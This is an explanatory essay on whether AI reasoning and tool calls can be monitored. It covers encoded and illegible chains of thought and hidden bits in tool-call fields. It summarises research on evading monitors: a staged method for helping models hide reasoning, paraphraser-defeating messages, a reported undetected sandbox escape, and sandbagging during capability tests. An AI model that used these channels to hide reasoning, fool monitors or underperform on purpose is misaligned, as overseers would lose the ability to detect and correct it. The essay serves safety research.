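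The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a vocabulary of this kind that grew sharply during training but never settled into a stable dictionary. It grew faster on ordinary capability tests than on alignment tests. If the words had developed mainly to hide misbehaviour, one would expect faster growth on the alignment tests.

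Models also mix languages. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports that Apollo found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a reader who knows the language could follow them. They were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, which suggests that some were a symptom of failure.

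Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined 90,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that the best performers were among the least legible. Capable models might benefit from a style that is hard to follow, or the training that makes them capable might happen to make their writing worse.

These observations don't show that the models use the illegible parts of their reasoning to compute. The closest evidence is that mixing languages can affect performance, but *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) notes that the impact is debated. Researchers could test for use by replacing the strange words in a model's reasoning with plain equivalents, or with unrelated words, and measuring how often the answer changes. With open models, they should also repeat the test on more than one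 hosting service, because a faulty installation can garble a model's text.

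## Information carried by tool calls and other structured outputs

An overseer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still check its tool calls, which have a fixed format and come before any action. But the format limits only part of what a call contains.

Suppose a customer-service agent files tickets with a tool that has a priority field and a note field. The schema fixes the field names, requires text in both fields, and permits four priorities: low, normal, high and urgent. It does not constrain what the note means, which tool the agent calls first, how often it files a ticket, or what it writes to a file or memory store that it will read in a later session.

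### How many bits fit in a call

Like a concept score, a typed field can carry at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of values it can take. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this limit to agents' outputs. The priority field therefore carries at most 2 bits per call. The table compares it with other choices an agent might have.

| Choice | Possibilities | Most bits |
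|---|---|---|
| One of four priorities | 4 | 2 |
| One of four priorities, or no ticket | 5 | 2.3 |
| The order in which to read six files | 720 | 9.5 |
| A note of 200 keyboard characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |

Sending the contents of one full note through the priority field would take 657 calls. A note that must read as ordinary English carries far less, but twenty free choices between two wordings would still carry as much information as ten priority values. These figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models send.

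An agent can hide information in a structured output through choices that don't matter to the task. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a status message with three fields, in which an agent can write the action as either "report" or "notify". The fields can go in six orders, so with the two synonyms there are twelve versions of the same message, enough to carry about 3.6 bits. The agent has no such choice when the task determines a field's value. If company rules make a ticket urgent, the agent can use the priority as a signal only by filing the ticket wrongly, and anyone who knows the rules could notice.

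Software can remove this freedom in how a message is written by converting every message to one standard form before passing it on, but a free-text note has no standard form. The conversion also only hides the encoded information from the recipient. If the original call stays in the model's own context, the model can still read what it encoded there.

### Stated reasons and the calls that follow

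A valid call may not follow from the reasons an agent gave for it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with language models that played poker and returned each move in a structured format. When Wang read each decision from a separate, labelled line, it differed from the move only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Comparing the moves with the prose before them gave much higher rates, 26.4% and 22.0%, but most of this was measurement error. The prose often mentioned several possible moves, and the software picked out the wrong one.

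The larger gap was between the reasoning and that labelled decision. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, Haiku put these chances at 42% and 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even chance by more than five points, but it decided only to match the bet. Haiku misapplied its rule in about a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of those mistakes were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

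A reader can catch such mistakes because the numbers, rule and decision are all in the text. Catching them is harder if the model decides first and then writes a justification. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the models had written any reasoning, linear probes predicted whether they would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks tested.

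The researchers then added a vector to the activations that pushed the models towards or away from making a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for a song and the only tool set the volume, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the added vector, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

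These results don't prove that the early decision determines whether the model calls a tool. Some requests may have come with no tools at all, in which case a probe could predict "no call" from the prompt alone. The researchers also kept adding the vector while the models were reasoning, so it may have changed the decision then.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes of a model's activations with predictions made from the text alone, and reaches a different result. The model decides whether to intervene. Through most of the reasoning, the probes predicted the decision little better than the text did, but by the end their AUC had risen to 0.976. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.997 from the start, compared with 0.621 for the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that reasoning can affect actions. When the researchers transplanted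 partial reasoning from one decision to another, the agents' actions followed the transplanted text. Whether a decision comes before the reasoning probably depends on the model and the task.

A model sometimes recognises that it needs a tool but doesn't call it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures the share of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning and 1.96 points for the reasoning version. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that such failures occur even when a model's activations strongly indicate that it needs the tool. A missing call is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't recognise the need for one.

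### Reasoning written into arguments and comments

A free-text argument can also serve as a scratchpad. The call stays in the model's context, so the model can reread its working even if the tool does nothing with it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on competition mathematics was 25.0% without reasoning, 91.3% when it wrote its working in a tool argument, and 97.5% with ordinary reasoning.

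Comments in program code, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, can also carry a model's reasoning. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told four models to reason only in comments while solving mathematics problems. In most combinations of model and problem set, this worked at least as well as ordinary written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash got 100% of a set of school problems right with comments and 89% with an ordinary chain of thought. Three of the four models got only 3% to 10% of the hardest problems right when answering without any reasoning, which suggests that such problems require written reasoning somewhere.

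In both studies, the researchers told the models where to write. There is little direct evidence that models move their reasoning without being told to when someone restricts their usual channel. In *What Is Reasoning* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher reports that older models with thinking disabled sometimes reasoned in a command-line tool and sent their thoughts to /dev/null, a destination that discards everything it receives. The text would still have been in the call for the model to read. But this is an anecdote, and Ronacher didn't count how often it happened or test whether it helped the models.

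Developers may also tell a model to reason inside a tool. One system prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tells the model to use a Python tool for internal reasoning and says that the user will not see the code. A monitor that skips the code would miss part of the reasoning. Unlike encoded reasoning, this reasoning is usually in ordinary language or code, so an overseer who finds it can follow it.

### Agents that exchange activations

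When several agents work together, people can also look for reasoning in the messages they exchange. Some experimental systems replace these messages with activations. As a transformer processes a text, it stores a set of numbers for each token in a *KV cache*, which it uses to produce later tokens. One agent can pass its cache to another, which then continues as if it had processed the text itself.

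*Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 methods for passing caches or other internal representations between agents. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation.

A cache has vastly more capacity than text. Take a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each. Its cache holds

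32 × 2,048 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits

per token, about 60,000 times the 17.2 bits calculated earlier for a written token. A person can't read any of it directly.

It is less clear whether agents benefit from the extra capacity. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that exchanging caches is consistently more accurate than exchanging text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which exchanging activations matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit which found that overall accuracy doesn't show how much the exchanged activations contributed. Speed may be a stronger incentive. In early experiments reported in *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), exchanging caches was 8.5 times faster than exchanging text. For now, the agents in all deployed systems of this kind communicate in text, according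 to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*.

### Reading six channels at once

An agent leaves text in several places, so checking only one can miss information in the others. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular facts, for example after someone asks a company to erase their personal data. Earlier benchmarks mostly test unlearning by asking the model directly and checking its answer.

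The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 of them for the system to forget. In each test, they put the facts in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of text passages or a database. An agent with three lookup tools then answered questions about the people. A question counted as a leak if the fact appeared in any of six channels:

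- the reasoning;
- the arguments of tool calls;
- the tool calls together with their results;
- the retrieved passages;
- the final answer;
- a summary that the benchmark requested afterwards.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often Llama, before any unlearning, leaked facts about the people it was supposed to forget. Figures are percentages of all questions, except in the answer and summary columns, which leave out runs that produced no answer or no summary, respectively.

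| Location of the facts | Arguments | Calls and results | Answer | Summary | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Prompt | 3.8 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 22.3 |
| Text passages | 0.8 | 60.2 | 20.3 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| Database | 0.2 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 0.0 | 85.5 |

Llama's reasoning contained none of the facts, and its arguments, the only part of a tool call that the model writes, contained few. Nearly all the leaks in the third column came from text that the tools returned. In eight other models that the researchers accessed through public services, the arguments contained the fact on at most 20.5% of questions.

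The benchmark recorded no leaks through the retrieval channel for any of these models. This is odd, because the agent could get facts from the text passages only by using its search tool. The zero may reflect how the benchmark records search results, so it isn't good evidence that retrieval is safe.

Yu and colleagues then applied unlearning methods, including StaR, which redacts reasoning steps that would reveal a fact. When the facts were in the database, StaR cut the share of Llama's answers containing the fact from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the share of questions with a leak in any channel hardly changed, at 85.7% compared with 85.5%. The researchers describe the fact as migrating to the tool results, but the results had contained it just as often before, so StaR seems to have removed the fact from many answers without removing it from the tool results.

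K-Bench therefore measures failed unlearning, not whether a model uses tool calls for its own reasoning. The fact it tests for is the answer to the user's question, and finding that answer in a channel doesn't show that the model used the channel to compute anything.

Another method, ECO, corrupts the person's name before the model processes it, so the agent can't look up the right record. When the facts were in the database, ECO reduced Llama's leaks to zero in every channel, but 73% of runs failed to finish properly, up from 9%. When the facts were in the passages or the database, most answers under ECO gave another person's details, which the benchmark doesn't count as a leak.

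K-Bench also misses a value split across channels. If an agent put a person's year of birth in a tool argument and the day and month in its reasoning, neither channel would contain the full date, but someone who read both would know it. The search could also miss a value written in a private code. Yu and colleagues ask a fixed set of questions without follow-ups, so they describe the measured leakage as a lower bound on what a persistent attacker could extract.

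Even with these limits, reading all six channels instead of only the final answer changed Yu and colleagues' verdict on an unlearning method in 14 of 57 combinations of method, model and location. The summary was the most revealing channel for facts in the weights, and the tool results were the most revealing for facts in text passages. An overseer who could check only one channel would therefore need to know where the information was stored.

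Researchers could use the same approach to test whether models move their reasoning elsewhere when they can't write it all in the chain of thought. They would limit a model's chain of thought without mentioning its tools, then look for the missing reasoning in tool-call arguments, code comments and files. If they found any, they could blank it out and check whether accuracy falls.

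## What oversight can rest on an enforced interface

An overseer who reads an interface usually wants to conclude that because it shows no sign of X, the model is not doing X. For a language model, X might be copying its own weights to an outside server. For a medical classifier, X might be basing a diagnosis on something other than the patient's body. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The interface carries the computation behind the output.
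2. Its contents mean what they say.
3. Nothing relevant to X passes beside it.
4. Training has not changed any of this since someone last tested it.

A classifier whose answers change when people correct its concepts may still rely on a residual channel, so the premises need separate tests.

| Premise | Test for a concept model | Test for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The interface carries the computation | Enter true and false concept values and see whether answers follow | Compare performance with and without writing on tasks as hard as X |
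| Its contents mean what they say | Compare the label information in the scores with that in the true concepts | Have another model reword the text and see whether performance holds up |
| Nothing relevant passes beside it | Switch off the residual, and train fresh classifiers on it | Search tool arguments, code comments and saved files |
| Training has not changed this | Repeat the tests after every training stage | Repeat the tests, and check whether any reward depended on the text |

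A test can refute a premise, but passing it only makes the premise more likely to be true, because newly trained classifiers often find what an adversary missed. Small doubts also add up, so if each of the four premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

Somebody also has to notice the sign of X and act on it in time. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned reliance on readable reasoning because "detection is not prevention". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, but a model could do a lot of damage in that hour.

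### Safety cases built on written reasoning

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes several kinds. An inability case argues that the system could not cause the harm, a control case argues that safeguards would stop it, and a trustworthiness case argues that the system would reliably choose not to cause it. Developers have mostly relied on inability cases, which become harder to make as models improve.

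Schulz's proposal keeps the inability argument but applies it only to the model without its chain of thought. It claims that the model can't do X without writing out intermediate steps, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made X possible. If both claims are true, the text doesn't have to faithfully describe everything the model computes, and the model could do harmless work in its activations without weakening the case.

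To test the first part, researchers run the usual tests for dangerous abilities while preventing written reasoning. They can overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if it works through the problem in its answer, and underestimate it if they don't provide filler tokens or if the model deliberately does badly (sandbagging).

For the second part, they try to help the model evade the monitor. Schulz recommends a method from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, which gives the model more help at each step:

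1. Explain how the monitoring works.
2. Suggest specific ways to hide reasoning.
3. Provide unmonitored space for planning.
4. Use automated search to improve the strategies.
5. Train the model with rewards for evading the monitor.

Models evaded the monitor some of the time with specific suggestions, more often with automated search, and completely after enough reward training. Schulz argues that a control case for a widely deployed model must allow for every kind of help a prompt can give, because the model may read about these methods during deployment, even in the research papers on them. A trustworthiness case can require less, since the monitor only has to work in pre-release testing. How much reward training to allow for is an open problem, because nobody has a rigorous way to compare it with the pressure a model faces in ordinary training.

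A model could also sandbag by pretending that it can't hide its reasoning, or by avoiding the behaviour that rewards would reinforce during training. A safety case meant to work without trusting the model therefore still assumes that the model tried its best in the tests. The safety case also covers only the harm it was written for. If a model could cause a catastrophe without any written reasoning, that possibility needs a separate safety case.

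### Closing the channels by design

Some people would accept a less capable model to get one that people can check. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". In a concept model, this would mean passing on only hard concepts and having no residual. For language models, Schulz collects several designs that would make hidden channels harder to use:

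- A separate model paraphrases the chain of thought before the main model reads it again, which may scramble a message hidden in the choice of words.
- The model splits a task into parts and gives each to a separate copy that sees only what it needs. A hidden message then has to be in exactly the part that the right copy receives.
- A frozen model, which no longer learns, takes over the reasoning at a random point. The trained model has to write something the frozen one can use, so a private code doesn't help.
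- A frozen copy runs in parallel, and its stored activations replace those of the trained model. The trained model then gains less from hiding information in its own activations.

These designs can reduce performance or use more computing power, which safety researchers call the monitorability tax. They also don't guarantee that the channels are closed. In one experiment that Schulz cites, two language models learned to get hidden messages past a paraphraser when researchers trained them hard enough to do so.

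### Measuring and reporting reliance

Another view, Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of benign leakage, is that a model may keep a side channel if people can still correct its concepts. Users could see from Debot and Marra's reliance score how much the model depends on that channel. Under Guide Labs' coverage condition, an explanation must likewise include a figure for the share it leaves out.

For language models, Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations, and consider these results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version, or might accept a small fall if supervising the reasoning made the model much better aligned. They therefore treat readable reasoning as one safety benefit to weigh against others.

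Such reports are more useful if developers measure the same things. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its main score, g-mean². The score multiplies the share of target cases that a monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easier measures, legibility and coverage, that any capable language model can apply. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. However, a justification that a model writes after settling on its answer can score well on both.

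### Relying on tasks that need written reasoning

A third view is that oversight can rely on the difficulty of causing severe harm. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms will probably require long planning and efforts to avoid detection, so a model would have to write down some of its reasoning, by default in readable language. This approach needs no new architecture and doesn't make the model less accurate.

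They also acknowledge that the argument has limits, since a model could write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, even on a hard task. They leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI agents with high-stakes work. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a monitor may still catch misbehaviour, but they don't consider a clean chain of thought strong evidence of safety.

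### Where the views part

One disagreement is about how much accuracy to give up. In the bird task with 22 concepts, the leaky model was about 26 points more accurate than the non-leaky one. The loss in accuracy is much less clear for frontier language models because, as Schulz noted in 2025, researchers had tested few of the proposed designs. Keeping the channels open also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the activity it monitors.

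People also disagree about whether average scores measure rare harmful cases well enough. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of innocent ones, for a g-mean² of 0.855. If it then stops catching one kind of misbehaviour that makes up a thousandth of the bad cases, the score falls only to 0.854. Testing for that misbehaviour directly takes many runs. If it happens in one run in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it, and about 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Average scores are useful for comparing models and noticing large changes, but an overseer worried about a rare harm has to test for it directly.

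Closing a channel would avoid this problem, because a closed channel can't carry rare information either. The argument from necessity also applies to rare cases, but only if the harm requires written reasoning.

It is unclear how long that will be true. Models can already do much more without writing than they could a year ago, and OpenAI expects them to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Schulz's inability tests would therefore have to be repeated for every new model, since one model may pass the test for a particular harm and the next may fail it.

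AISI's sandbox tests give some support to the idea that models are easier to oversee when their tasks are harder. 凤凰网科技 reports results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts it carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions, but this may be because complicated escapes leave more traces. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had to write its plans down.

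### Commitments not to train against reasoning text

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought directly during reinforcement learning, because such grading can teach a model to hide its intent. OpenAI argues that without it, a model learns that it can reason in its chain of thought without punishment.

OpenAI has broken this policy by accident, and Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted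 to avoid this.

Redwood suggests that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. An automated test can cover far more cases by changing the reasoning, leaving the rest of the run alone and checking whether the reward changes.

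OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards the graders gave, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees but describes a case that this evidence would not reveal.

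The graders affected 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader lowers its reward only when it does. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. This would involve 15 training runs in a million. The review gives a figure ten times too high, and argues that frontier training is so large that even this small fraction could involve more training than most published experiments on the subject. The corrected figure weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

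Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to suppress concerning thoughts at roughly 3%. Even if they did, it expects their reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action as they took it. The main loss would be earlier evidence about the models' goals.

A ban on grading the text also leaves other pressures in place. Rewards for a model's final output can affect how it reasons, and later models may pick up habits from training on earlier models' outputs. Schulz adds that if developers fix only the problems a monitor finds, the remaining problems will tend to be those it can't detect.

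A complete ban might also rule out useful training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, without using a monitor. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. But a private code could also carry that information, so developers would still have to check that people can read the text.

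All of these policies are voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach danger limits. Developers depend on readable reasoning to different degrees. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, though its monitoring also uses classifiers that read activations. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's risk report for Mythos relied little on readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, but that the company is still working towards full safety cases.

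### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires transparency and explanations but doesn't require a readable stage inside a model. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. A developer could try to meet either requirement without a concept layer or a chain of thought.

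The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that under the code, developers evaluate how well people can monitor a model and report the results to the EU's AI Office. But a developer could meet this reporting duty by truthfully reporting a poor result, without making the model easier to monitor.

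OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI transparency law, and draws on the ISO 42001 standard. ISO 42001 covers an organisation's processes for managing AI, so complying with it doesn't show that a model's decisions pass through anything people can read.

### What a medical classifier's report should state

A hypothetical classifier examines photographs of skin lesions and recommends a biopsy for suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It predicts eight concepts, such as an irregular border, and passes them on as yes-or-no values. A residual of 16 unlabelled activations also feeds the output. The developers test it on 10,000 photographs, first with the residual on and then with it off.

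| Recommendation | Melanomas | Harmless lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy in both modes | 680 | 700 |
| Biopsy only with the residual on | 240 | 200 |
| Biopsy only with the residual off | 20 | 110 |
| No biopsy in either mode | 60 | 7,990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The recommendation changes for 570 photographs, so the Sidechannel Independence Score is 94.3%. The model finds 920 melanomas with the residual on, but it would miss 240 of them (26%) with the residual off. The overall score is high despite this reliance on the residual because most of the photographs show harmless lesions.

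The table also shows that if the residual channel were closed, the model would find 700 melanomas instead of 920, though it would recommend 90 fewer unnecessary biopsies. Retraining it without a residual might recover some of the lost accuracy.

A clinician may want to know whether the model relies on something irrelevant. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with ink before photographing it, and a model could learn that ink predicts melanoma. Ink isn't among the eight concepts, so the list can't show whether the model uses it. The developers could digitally remove the ink from 300 marked photographs. If 45 recommendations change with the residual on and none change with it off, the ink affects the output through the residual. If recommendations also change with the residual off, the ink must be affecting the concept predictions.

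Before a clinician relies on the concepts, the report should state:

- how accurate each concept is, for different skin tones and types of camera;
- how many recommendations depend on the residual, with separate figures for melanomas and harmless lesions;
- whether the concept values carry more information about the diagnosis than the true concepts do;
- whether fresh classifiers can find copies of the concepts in the residual, tested separately for melanomas and harmless lesions;
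- how often correcting a concept turns a right recommendation into a wrong one;
- which irrelevant features the developers tested, and which they did not;
- which version of the model they tested, since retraining can change all of these results.

The software could also run both modes for each patient and tell the clinician when their recommendations differ. A difference wouldn't mean the recommendation to biopsy is wrong. In this example, 55% of the biopsies recommended only with the residual on are for melanomas, compared with 49% of those recommended in both modes. A clinician who ignored every recommendation that the concepts didn't support would therefore miss many cancers. Agreement between the modes also doesn't prove that the concepts decided the case, as in the waterbird example.

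The clinician can still use the concepts to notice when the model has misread a border and correct the error. For the 240 melanomas that the model finds only with the residual on, the report should state that the listed concepts do not explain the recommendation.
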